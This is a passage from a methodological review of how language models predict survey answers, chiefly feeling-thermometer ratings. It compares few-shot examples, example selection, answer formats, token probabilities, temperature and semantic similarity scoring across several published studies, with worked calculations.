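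The link between profile and rating is the hardest to learn. The two men in the prompt differ in age, race, marital status, education and party, and the examples don't show which of these explains the 45-degree difference in their ratings. Adding a few more people hardly helps. With three Democrats and three Republicans, and a standard deviation of 25 degrees within each party, the difference between the two average ratings has a standard error of about 20 degrees, which is at least as large as many real differences between the parties. A model that predicts a warmer rating for Democrats is therefore relying mostly on what it learned in training, to which six examples add little.

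A researcher can test whether a model uses the link between profiles and ratings by shuffling the ratings among the example profiles. Shuffling preserves the form and overall level of the ratings but removes that link. If the predictions are just as accurate with shuffled examples, the model had learned nothing from the examples about who gives which rating.

### How examples can mislead

Language models learn in training that a word that has just appeared several times in a text is likely to appear again. An answer that recurs in the examples can therefore become more likely as a prediction, whether or not it suits the person. Llama 2 70B, the only base model that did better without examples in the 2024 experiment, had this problem. One of its examples had the answer "Unsure", and the model gave that answer to many of the questions. It chose "Unsure" far less often when no example had used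 it, although the option was on the scale in both cases.

Zhao and colleagues varied the answers in the examples for a question about how people had traveled. Option 2 made up 82.4% of the predictions when every example had that answer and 57.8% when none did. The second figure is still a majority, so the model also had a strong prior toward option 2 apart from the examples. With randomly chosen examples, the share was 80.0%, perhaps because option 2 is a common answer and most random draws contain it.

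Whether this pull toward the examples helps depends on how wrong the model was to begin with. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a model's zero-shot predictions for a target are b degrees too high on average, and that with k random examples it moves a fraction w of the way toward their average rating. The expected squared error in the model's average prediction is then:

(1 − w)²b² + w²σ²/k

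The first term is the remaining part of the original bias. The second is the error the model picks up from the examples, because a handful of people never represents the population exactly. With b = 10 and σ = 30, the typical error in degrees (the square root of the formula) is as follows.

| Fraction moved toward the examples (w) | 2 examples | 5 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores them) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
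| 0.25 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 1 (copies their average) | 21.2 | 13.4 | 6.7 |

Five examples improve a model's predictions if it gives them moderate weight, but make the predictions worse if it copies them. If the model's bias is only 3 degrees without examples, moving its predictions halfway toward the average of five examples raises the error to about 7 degrees. A few real ratings can therefore reduce the accuracy of a model whose average prediction was already about right.

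### A test on group averages

Simmons and Savinov tested whether real data in the prompt could correct the extreme, uniform ratings that Bisbee and colleagues had found in ChatGPT. They used the same model, GPT-3.5, and a similar prompt, so that any improvement would come from the added data. Of 12,550 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, 4,397 had complete answers. Simmons and Savinov grouped these 4,397 by age, race, gender, income, education and party, and calculated each group's average rating of 11 targets: the two parties, liberals, conservatives, four racial and ethnic groups, Muslims, Christians and Jews.

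GPT-3.5 had to predict these group averages, and the researchers scored each prediction by its distance in degrees from the actual average. The prompt, however, described "a single person" and told the model to answer from that person's perspective.

In the first experiment, the prompt contained a table with the group's real average ratings for zero to ten of the 11 targets, and GPT-3.5 filled in the rest. This is the group equivalent of same-person context. For each number of known ratings, Simmons and Savinov drew five random selections. On average, the error fell as the number of known ratings rose. For non-Hispanic white groups it kept falling, but for non-Hispanic Black groups it stayed roughly level up to about six known ratings and then increased. Errors were generally larger for Republicans than for Democrats.

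In the second experiment, the prompt included zero, two, four or six completed tables before the final question, each with the profile of a different group and its ratings of all 11 targets. Simmons and Savinov again made five random draws. GPT-3.5's average error fell as the number of examples rose, regardless of how many ratings from the group being predicted were already in the prompt. But the error fell mainly for non-Hispanic white groups and hardly changed for the other racial groups.

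Simmons and Savinov think random sampling is the likely reason. About three-quarters of the respondents were non-Hispanic white, and Hispanic and non-Hispanic Black respondents made up about an eighth each. If each draw follows these shares, six examples for a white group include four or five other white groups on average. Six examples for a Black group include at least one other Black group only 55% of the time, and two examples only 23% of the time. If examples help more when they resemble the target group, white groups benefit most. An example group could also differ from the target in only one item, such as income, and white groups probably had more of these close matches in the data.

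This explanation is plausible, but Simmons and Savinov did not test it by choosing examples of the same race. Noise in the group averages may also be part of the explanation. The number of groups is given as 220 in the main text and 570 in the appendix, which means about 20 or 8 people per group. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, the average of eight people has a standard error of about 9 degrees. A model that predicted the group's true average exactly would still miss the recorded average by about 7 degrees on average, and by more than 11 if the group had only three members. Minority groups in the data were probably smaller, so their averages would be noisier. This would raise their measured error and hide some of any improvement.

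The study also has no simple baseline, such as averaging the ratings in the example tables and ignoring the profile. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 combined the examples with its knowledge of the target group or just moved its predictions toward the ratings it was shown.

### A test with individual profiles

Zhao and colleagues made a larger comparison in their benchmark, LLM-S³. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two small open models, LLaMA 3.0 8B and LLaMA 3.1 8B, with no examples and with five, and repeated each test three times. On the 2020 ANES, the profile gave a person's age, home ownership, income, voting intention, political activities and ratings of other public figures, so even the zero-shot prompt contained a good deal of information about the person.

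In one sample prompt, the models have to predict a man's rating of Clarence Thomas, a conservative Supreme Court justice, from his background and his ratings of other politicians. The man is a 40-year-old homeowner with an income between $5,000 and $9,999 who has taken no part in politics. He rated Mike Pence and Andrew Yang at 15, and Nancy Pelosi, Marco Rubio, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Nikki Haley at 0. He seems to dislike politicians of both parties, so a low rating is a sensible guess.

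The first solved example is a 69-year-old homeowner who rated Pence, Yang, Anthony Fauci, Joe Biden and Donald Trump at 60. The correct answer, this person's rating of Clarence Thomas, is also 60. A model could infer that someone who gives everybody the same rating will do so again, which would help with the 40-year-old. But it could equally infer that people generally rate Thomas at about 60, which would make its predictions worse. The example adds little information about the answer format, because both versions of the prompt ask for a single number and show what the reply should look like.

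The benchmark scores thermometer ratings of Barack Obama, Biden and Trump using the distribution score described in the section on accuracy, for which higher is better. It uses individual accuracy to score three yes-or-no questions about whether the person had attended a political meeting, posted about politics online or given money to a political organization.

| ANES 2020 | Thermometer score, zero-shot | Thermometer score, five examples | Yes-or-no accuracy, zero-shot | Yes-or-no accuracy, five examples |
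|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.574 | 0.557 | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.558 | 0.546 | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA 3.0 8B | 0.488 | 0.465 | 78.3% | 76.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.468 | 75.3% | 73.6% |

All eight results were slightly worse with examples, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's thermometer score fell by 0.012, while its standard deviation over the three runs was 0.03 without examples and 0.05 with them. The eight comparisons are not independent, because the models predicted the same survey and may have seen the same examples, so the eight declines are weaker evidence that examples hurt than eight independent declines would be.

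On the separate thermometers, the score for Trump fell for all four models, and the drop was larger than the variation between runs for every model except GPT-3.5. The results for the other two thermometers were mixed, with Obama's score rising for two models and Biden's for one.

Results on the yes-or-no questions are a poor guide to results on feeling thermometers. The profile included the person's total participation score and their answers about the other political activities. If that score counts the activities, a model could have found the missing answer by subtraction. Accuracies of around 80% suggest that the models did not do this, with or without five solved examples in the prompt.

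Across all the datasets, examples raised average accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 44.5% to 45.3% and lowered the average score on numeric questions from 0.530 to 0.515. The whole gain on multiple-choice questions comes from one dataset, the records of a video website. Without that dataset, examples lowered average accuracy from 43.4% to 42.5%. On the website dataset's question about how much people watch on weekdays, examples raised LLaMA 3.0's accuracy from 38.7% to 71.0% and LLaMA 3.1's from 50.3% to 73.1%. This dataset is also the only one of seven in which examples improved the average score on numeric questions.

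One possible reason is that the training text doesn't show how active the users of a particular website are, so a few real examples help a lot. The training text contains a lot about public opinion of Trump, so examples may help less there.

Elsewhere, examples had inconsistent effects. In a survey of employees, five examples raised LLaMA 3.1's accuracy on stress from 16.7% to 24.3% but cut its accuracy on job satisfaction from 33.5% to 23.3%. Guessing on these five-option questions gives 20%. On two GSS questions about work, all four models did worse on average with examples. In a separate test on GSS questions about government spending, Zhao and colleagues instead gave LLaMA 3.1 a phrase of background, such as a reference to American environmental policy in 2022. Accuracy rose by 7% to 24% in relative terms. For familiar subjects, a phrase of background may help more than five other respondents'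 answers.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies used GPT-3.5, so the choice of model can't explain the whole disagreement. What the researchers measured may explain much of it. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a politician. In group A, half the people give 5 and half give 55, for an average of 30. In group B, half give 45 and half give 95, for an average of 70. Without examples, a model exaggerates the difference and predicts 10 for everyone in A and 90 for everyone in B. With examples, it predicts the correct averages, 30 and 70.

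| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the group averages | 20 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error for individuals | 25 | 25 |
| Root mean squared error for individuals | 32 | 25 |
| LLM-S³ distribution score, five equal bins | 0.47 | 0 |

The examples have given the model a perfect score on the measure that Simmons and Savinov used but a very poor score on the LLM-S³ measure, because nobody's real rating falls in the two bins that the model now uses. This case is extreme, but the two measures also conflict for any politician whom people either love or hate. Examples that make a model's ratings less extreme will tend to bring them closer to group averages but may move them further from the two peaks in the actual ratings. This might be why scores for Trump fell so consistently.

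The examples also differed greatly, with each one in LLM-S³ giving a single person's rating of the target, while Simmons and Savinov used whole tables for other groups. If these tables contained group averages, as the description suggests, six of them summarized the answers of roughly 50 to 120 people. The second term in the earlier formula would then be far smaller, so moving GPT-3.5's predictions toward the examples would be much less risky.

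Examples may also have helped the LLM-S³ models less because those models already had the person's ratings of other politicians. This explanation is weaker, because examples reduced the error in the group study even when GPT-3.5 had some of the group's own ratings.

Neither study reports how close the predictions came to individuals' thermometer ratings, or whether examples improved the ranking of respondents. Both results could occur if the examples only shifted the predictions up or down overall, without helping the model predict who likes whom.

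### Choosing the examples

Random selection is the simplest method, and it represents the population correctly on average. But any particular draw of five respondents may be unusual and will often leave out small groups.

Researchers can balance the examples by group or by answer. Balancing by group, for example by including equal numbers of white, Black and Hispanic respondents, addresses the problem that Simmons and Savinov describe. Balancing by answer means including cold, neutral and warm ratings equally often. Zhao and colleagues recommend balancing by answer and say that the travel question led them to adopt it. The test shows that predictions follow the mix of examples, but it compared only sets in which all, none or a random share of the examples had option 2, so it does not show that a balanced set gives more accurate predictions. Balancing by answer can also misrepresent public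 opinion. If 80% of people feel warm toward the police, only a third of the examples in a balanced prompt would show warm ratings.

Similarity-based selection picks the respondents whose profiles are closest to the target person's. For the 58-year-old woman, these might be other Republican-leaning women in their fifties. In theory, this should work well. In the earlier example, where the profile explains 40% of the variance, predicting a person's rating from the average of five random people's ratings gives an RMSE of 33 degrees, compared with 30 for the overall mean. If the five people have exactly the same profile as the target person, the RMSE is about 25, close to the best possible 23. Exact matches are rare in a real survey, so the actual gain would be smaller. The average of the selected respondents' ratings is also the baseline for the language model, which adds nothing if its predictions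 are no more accurate.

The evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. The study closest in form is *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predictive Analysis of Human Misery* (Seal, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2025), in which models read descriptions of unpleasant situations and predicted how miserable people would find them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Few-shot prompts, which contained either a fixed set of examples or examples similar in meaning to the new description, consistently did better than zero-shot prompts. But the models were rating events, and people presumably agree more about the misery of a given event than about labor unions. Examples that help a model place events on a misery scale can't show where an individual stands on a question that divides people with the same profile.

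In text classification, similar examples have not reliably beaten random ones. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o-mini identified sentences that express an opinion, its F1-score was 0.76 with random examples, 0.75 with deliberately dissimilar ones and 0.70 with similar ones. Of two other models tested, one did better with random examples than with similar ones, and the other did equally well with both. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports that in finding links between software requirements, a diverse set of examples significantly improved on random selection, but similar examples did not. These results transfer only loosely to surveys, because people with similar profiles tend to have somewhat similar attitudes, while sentences that share most of their words can still need different labels.

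The choice of examples matters less when there are many of them. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes combining a few examples chosen for their similarity to the new case with a much larger random set. The random set is the same for every prediction, so the software can process it once and reuse the result, which saves money. In a thermometer study, the large set could show where ratings usually fall, and the similar respondents could add information about people like the target respondent.

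Reusing examples across respondents also changes the kind of error they cause. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use the same 20 examples of a GSS question for every respondent. If the answers in such a set are too warm, they can push every prediction in the same direction. This may leave the ranking of respondents unchanged, but the predicted average will be wrong. Drawing new random examples for each respondent turns much of this shared bias into noise, which cancels out in the average but makes individual predictions less accurate.

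The order of the examples may itself affect the predictions, for instance if they are biased toward the last answer in the prompt. This effect can't be separated out in the group study because each random draw changed both the examples and their order. A researcher could measure it by shuffling the same examples several times and checking how much the predictions change.

### Newer models

Few studies directly compare zero-shot and few-shot prompting for individual survey answers in models released in 2025 and 2026. Fröhling and colleagues' September 2026 study of profiles used only zero-shot prompts and left few-shot prompting for future work. GPT-3.5's response to examples may not carry over to newer models. Even within LLM-S³, changing the type of model had unpredictable results. On a survey of young people's tastes, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to reason before answering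 did 41% better in relative terms than the standard version, while a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model did 23% worse.

Five examples were a common choice when prompts had to be short, but current models accept prompts long enough for hundreds. The average of 100 random ratings has a standard error of 3 degrees, so a model could follow the examples closely with little risk that its average prediction would be far off. However, 100 people's answers are also enough to train a simple regression, which would then be the right baseline.

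Recent models still make errors that examples could correct. Huang and Lee had three of them predict Americans' views on vaccine safety without examples. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4-mini's average prediction was 0.67 points too favorable, Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.56 points too unfavorable, and Gemini 3 Flash's was almost exactly right. A fixed instruction to be more skeptical would help GPT-5.4-mini and harm Claude. Real respondents' answers could move both models' averages closer to the true one. They could hardly have improved Gemini's average, and five unrepresentative respondents could have made it worse.

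If the aim is only to correct the level, a researcher can instead put the overall distribution of answers in the prompt, as Ku and colleagues did in Taiwan. A sentence such as "30% of people rate unions below 40" can summarize a thousand respondents in less space than one solved case. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they had models invent whole populations of survey respondents. Telling the models how Americans had answered some questions about government spending improved the predicted distributions for other spending questions with all four models, from about 0.65 to between 0.66 and 0.69. The improvement was small but more consistent than any they got from five examples on the thermometers.

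## How the required answer format changes the prediction

Given the same profile and examples, a model can make different predictions depending on whether it is asked for a number or a sentence. The table shows how the main formats would look when predicting how the 58-year-old woman from the first section rates labor unions.

| Format | What the model returns | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Single integer | 60 | The same few numbers for nearly everyone |
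| Table of many targets | Ratings of unions, the police, Congress and others in one reply | Later ratings depend on earlier ones |
| Labeled ranges | C, where C stands for 41–60 | The order and labels of the options influence the choice |
| Probability for each range | 10% for 0–20, 25% for 21–40 and so on | The probabilities don't match how often people give each answer |
| Free text | "Unions do some good, but they have too much power" | The rating depends on how the researcher turns the text into a number |

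A model can also produce output that the software can't read. The small Llama model often did this in the zero-shot tests, but larger models rarely do it when the instructions are strict. When Suchecki and Florès asked one question at a time and told the models to return only the exact wording of one option, 19 of 420,000 answers were unusable.

### A single number

Asking for one integer is the simplest format. Zhao and colleagues used it for their thermometer questions, with 62 as the sample reply. By default, models tend to give rounder numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer knowledge and math questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence rating of 95 in 42% of cases, and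 Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68%.

The tendency to give very high numbers probably won't carry over to thermometers, because predicting someone's feelings is a different task from rating confidence in a math answer. The tendency to give round numbers might, since it persisted even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. Dai and Wang also found that every model's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. A researcher could ask for thermometer ratings on the shorter scale and multiply by five, but it isn't known whether this would improve predictions.

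Rounding adds little error to a good prediction, and people round their answers too. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 20 adds an error variance of about 20²/12, or 33. In the earlier example, where the best predictions had an error variance of 540, this would raise the RMSE from 23.2 to 23.9 degrees.

Predictions get much worse when a model gives a default answer regardless of the profile. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play consumers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product. The models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most real consumers answered 4 or 5. Instructions that pushed the models toward higher ratings made the distribution slightly more realistic but left the models worse at telling popular products from unpopular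 ones.

### Many targets in one reply

Putting many targets in one table saves money, but the model then predicts each row partly from the rows it has already written. If it happens to start by rating the Democratic Party at 70 for the Republican-leaning woman, its later ratings will probably be consistent with that unusual rating.

A person's answers to different questions are correlated, but models tend to exaggerate the correlation. *Probable but Not Valid* had 47 models answer 68 workplace survey questions in one reply for each of 100 Lithuanian employees. The average correlation between two questions was 0.36 for the median model and 0.25 in the employees' own answers. The study did not also have the models answer one question at a time, so the single reply may not be the cause of the higher correlation.

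*Beyond the Mean* compares two answer formats, using a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 false and 18 true claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The model received each person's demographics, political orientation, thinking style and exposure to information, and predicted the 36 ratings either in one reply or one at a time. The researchers tested both formats without examples and with five other respondents as examples. They scored each person's discernment, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones.

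| | Correlation with real discernment | Mean absolute error | Average discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | | | 1.09 |
| All at once, no examples | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| One at a time, no examples | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| All at once, five examples | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| One at a time, five examples | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.11 |

Without examples in the prompt, asking about one claim at a time improved the ranking of respondents and reduced the errors, compared with asking for all the answers in a single reply. It also better reproduced how discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false, correlates with 12 personal characteristics. The simulated correlations had the right sign for ten of the characteristics with separate questions and for seven with a single reply.

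The average discernment suggests that when the model received all the claims together, it sorted them into true and false from its own knowledge and attributed that knowledge to people who lacked it. Real examples reduced this exaggeration but added little when the model answered one claim at a time. However, the simulated distribution of discernment was closest to the real one when the model answered everything at once with five examples.

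Feeling thermometer questions have no correct answers, so the effect may be weaker for them. *Beyond the Mean* still suggests a risk with tables that list liberals beside conservatives, because a model could sort the targets into those the respondent likes and those the respondent dislikes. Bisbee and colleagues got almost the same ratings with separate prompts, but they used GPT-3.5.

### Choosing among labeled ranges

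A researcher can avoid odd numbers by dividing the thermometer into ranges and labeling them A to E. The model's choice may then depend on the letters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, to 43 models. The questions covered facts such as sex, income and health insurance, and the prompts contained no profile. For each question, the researchers moved the answers around so that every answer appeared under every letter, and averaged the probability that the model gave to the letter A. With k options, a model that responds only to the content should give it 1/k on average:

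A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

If a model gives A an average probability of 0.45 on a question with five ranges, its A-bias is 0.25, because an even split would give A 0.20. Every model had a substantial bias, and the bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Chat-tuned models were about as biased as base models. On the question about sex, GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on which answer came first.

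Averaging over all orders of the answer options removes the bias toward A, but many of the models' answers then approached an even split among the options, whatever the question. This can mislead anyone who asks which social group a model resembles, since a model that splits its answers evenly will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly divided. Chat-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, and those with more than 70 billion parameters came somewhat closer to the census figures. The models were not given a profile of a respondent. A profile should move the probabilities away from an even split, although it doesn't necessarily remove the bias toward A.

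Thermometer ranges have a natural order, so shuffling them would produce a strange question. A researcher can instead list them once from cold to warm and once from warm to cold, average the results, and use the difference between them to measure the order effect. Alternatively, the model can write the range itself, such as "41–60", instead of a letter.

### Reading the answer from token probabilities

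Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not wait for the models to write an answer. They read the probability of each possible next token, which gives a whole distribution from one request. For a thermometer, the researcher can then calculate an expected rating by multiplying each rating r by its probability and adding up the results:

expected rating = Σ r · p(r)

In an example from *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), GPT-3.5 rated the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery" and assigned a probability of 0.768 to a rating of 2, 0.195 to 3 and 0.037 to 1. The expected rating is 2.158, which is more precise than the 2 the model would have printed.

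An expected rating can also be one that the model would never give. If the model assigns the woman a 50% chance of rating unions at 15 and a 50% chance of rating them at 85, the expected rating is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 85 = 50, even though a rating of 50 has a probability of zero. The model predicts that she has strong feelings about unions, which are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the 50 does not mean that it predicts she is neutral.

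If a model gives equal probability to ratings of 15 and 85, and those probabilities are right, 50 is a defensible prediction. Its RMSE is 35, compared with 49.5 for predicting 15, although the mean absolute error is 35 for both and for every number in between. Recording the standard deviation as well, here 35, would distinguish this case from one in which the model puts all its probability on 50.

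Getting the probabilities takes care because a rating isn't always a single token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the probability of "8" as the first token covers the rating 8 and everything from 80 to 89. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes a solution for scores from 0 to 24, which is to multiply the probability of the number's tokens by the probability that no further digit follows. One rating can also correspond to several tokens. If "60" with a space before it and "60" without one each have a probability of 0.25, and "40" has only one version, with a probability of 0.40, then 60 is the more likely rating at 0.50, but software that always picks the most likely token would print 40. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so some of the 101 ratings may be missing.

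These probabilities are also often poor predictions. Chat-tuned models may begin a reply with "My answer is", and then the first token contains no information about the rating. The distributions can also be too wide. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that two answers drawn from the same persona's token probabilities agreed less often than the answers of a real person who was asked twice. The researchers therefore sharpened the distributions before using them.

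### What temperature changes

Temperature is a setting that rescales the token probabilities before the software picks a token. With T for the temperature, each probability becomes:

p(r)^(1/T) / Σ p(s)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible ratings s. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely ratings, and higher ones even it out. Suppose the model gives the woman a probability of 0.5 for 30, 0.3 for 50 and 0.2 for 70.

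| Temperature | P(30) | P(50) | P(70) | Expected rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 39 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 44 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 47 | 16 |

The sampling temperature changes the average rating as well as the spread whenever the distribution is lopsided. A researcher who sets it to zero to make results repeatable gets the most likely rating, which here is 14 degrees below the expected rating at a temperature of 1. A researcher who has the token probabilities does not need to repeat the question at each temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the mean and variance of ratings at different temperatures from a single set of these probabilities, which also avoids nearly all unreadable answers.

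A higher temperature can make simulated answers more varied, but it adds no information about the person. In Maier and colleagues' experiments, temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5 gave much the same results. Some newer models, including GPT-5-mini, don't offer the setting. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini, at its defaults, answer 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 profiles. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation in real people's answers that their profiles didn't explain, so asking the model repeatedly does not reproduce the range of answers among people who share a profile.

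### Asking for the probabilities directly

A model can also write out a probability for each range, which works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this method with collecting one-person answers. They used GPT-4o-mini and 84 political questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. This gave 1,680 group-question combinations.

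The model answered each question 20 times as a member of the group and, separately, stated in a single reply what percentage of the group would choose each option. The stated percentages were closer than the 20 answers to the real distribution in 77% of combinations and to the real average in 73%. Their average error in the mean was smaller by about 10% of the scale's width.

The answer formats differed most in spread. Stated distributions were slightly too wide on average. The one-person answers were far too narrow because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times, and their error in the standard deviation was about ten times as large. In groups where nearly everyone agreed, the one-person answers sometimes came closer to the real distribution because their spread was narrow.

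The two prompts differ in subject as well as format, since one is about a person and the other is about a group. It is reasonable for a model told to be a conservative white woman to give the most typical answer every time. Gong and colleagues also did not score predictions for individual respondents, so their result concerns only how closely the distribution of predicted answers matches the real one.

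*Probable but Not Valid* tests predictions about individuals. Besides the 47 ordinary models, it audits 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of writing text. The profiles contained 11 facts, mostly about the employee's job. The researchers compared the probabilities with each person's real answers using the ranked probability score, which penalizes a prediction more when its probability lies further from the true answer. The baseline used the answer frequencies of 163 other employees as the prediction for every person.

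All 14 decision models did worse than this baseline, which relied on how other people had answered, by between 6% and 55%. Their stated probabilities were still better than single answers, since rounding each distribution to one answer made the predictions 48% to 105% worse than the baseline. For 31 of the ordinary models, the researchers built distributions from up to 20 repeated answers per person. These were 41% to 104% worse than the baseline, mainly because they were too narrow.

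Most of the decision models' error came from misjudging the overall distribution of answers, which the baseline took from human data. The models ranked respondents about as well as a regression trained on the same 163 people, with average correlations between 0.10 and 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the regression. Even the regression improved on the baseline by only 1%, so these profiles, which lacked party and ideology, contained very little information about how a person would answer.

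Someone who has a predicted distribution of answers for each person still has to choose one answer to record, and every method has a drawback. The researchers compared the rounded expected rating, the most likely answer and a random draw. Random draws made the overall distribution of answers much more realistic for every model, but they weakened the correlations between questions, by more than half for seven of the 14 models, because each answer was drawn separately. A simulated person could then be warm toward the police and cold toward the army purely by chance.

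The choice also affects which models look best. On the audit's overall score, a decision model called Jev 1.13 would rank 27th among the 47 ordinary models if its expected ratings were rounded, and 5th if its most likely answers were used. The model's predictions were the same in both cases, and much of the gain came from the least stable part of the score. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

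### Free text and semantic similarity

Language models learn mainly from sentences, so a model may express a person's attitude better in words than in numbers. Maier and colleagues developed semantic similarity rating, a method that turns such words into a rating. The model writes a short reply as the respondent. An embedding model then converts the reply and each of five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between the reply and each anchor is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers.

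Most of these similarities are nearly equal, because "I'd definitely buy it" and "I'd never buy it" are about the same subject. The method therefore subtracts the lowest similarity from all five before turning them into probabilities. With s for the similarity to an anchor:

p(k) = (sₖ − s_min) / Σ (sⱼ − s_min)

Suppose a researcher adapted this method to a thermometer with anchors for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 degrees, and the woman's simulated reply had a similarity of 0.60, 0.64, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.66 to the respective anchors. Subtracting the lowest similarity, 0.60, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.06, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0, 0.125, 0.31, 0.375 and 0.19. The expected rating is about 66. Without the subtraction, it would be about 52, and almost any other reply would also get a rating near 50. The result depends on differences of a few hundredths, and the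 wording of the anchors can easily shift it. Maier and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over six sets of anchors.

The method comes from market research. Its developers work for either Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, or PyMC Labs, a consultancy. They tested it on 57 surveys about new personal care products, with 9,300 responses from American consumers. They compared it with direct ratings and with a follow-up rating, in which the same model converts the reply into a number from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. A match of 1 means the real and simulated distributions are identical. The last column shows the correlation between the simulated averages and the 57 products' real popularity, as a percentage of the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

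| Format | Match with the human distribution | Tracking of product popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 80% |
| Free text, then follow-up rating | 0.72 | 85% |
| Free text, then semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% |

Three-quarters of the improvement in the distribution came with the follow-up rating, so most of the benefit doesn't require embeddings. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share was about half. But the follow-up prompt included examples of which statements deserve which rating, and Maier and colleagues found that the examples were necessary.

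The comparison also favors semantic similarity because the researchers adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys. On another question, about how relevant the product was, semantic similarity still matched the distribution better (0.81 against 0.62), but the follow-up rating tracked the differences between products better (91% against 82%).

None of these figures measures individual accuracy, which can be poor even when the overall distribution of answers is realistic. In a further test, the researchers removed the demographic facts from Gemini's prompts. The match with the human distribution was 0.91, higher than in any row of the table, but the tracking of product popularity fell from 92% to 50%. Gemini produced a realistic distribution with no information about the people and little use of the information about the products.

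It is unclear whether the method transfers to political attitudes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies it to agreement with political statements, so it is at least practical there. The main difficulty is that embeddings reflect subject matter as well as opinion, so a text that attacks unions resembles one that defends them. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compares people's written opinions on abortion with statements they had rated. Similarity tracked the ratings much better after the embeddings were adapted to the topic, and the rank correlation rose above 0.7 on one set of responses. An ordinary embedding model may therefore measure political warmth poorly.

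Converting text into a number also adds errors. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that semantic similarity gave the expected rating for 65% to 77% of 69 test statements, while Claude and GPT-4o got 87% and 83% right when they rated the statements directly. Anchors in everyday language raised the similarity method's accuracy by 29 percentage points over formal ones. The language models' direct ratings had only about a quarter of the variance of the similarity-based ratings, which the researchers regard as false precision. But a less accurate method also produces more varied ratings, so greater variance is not an advantage in itself. To use the similarity method for a feeling thermometer, a researcher would need to test the anchors on people who had both written about a target and rated it.

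### Eight methods compared, and the effect of reasoning

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of formats, covering most of those above. They generated 32 million answers with ten open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They predicted votes in the 2016 ANES and two German election surveys, as well as 500 Americans' answers to seven five-point questions about social change. The table gives the average change in F1-score compared with reading the first token's probabilities. For the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, the last column shows how closely answers agreed when the researchers reversed the options or replaced letters with full text. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

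| Method | Votes, ANES 2016 | Social change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only valid options allowed | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| The same, after "My answer is" | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| One valid option | +0.15 | +0.02 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then one valid option | +0.14 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| A stated probability for each option | +0.12 | +0.01 | 0.60 |
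| Free text, then one option | +0.13 | +0.04 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then probabilities | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0.69 |

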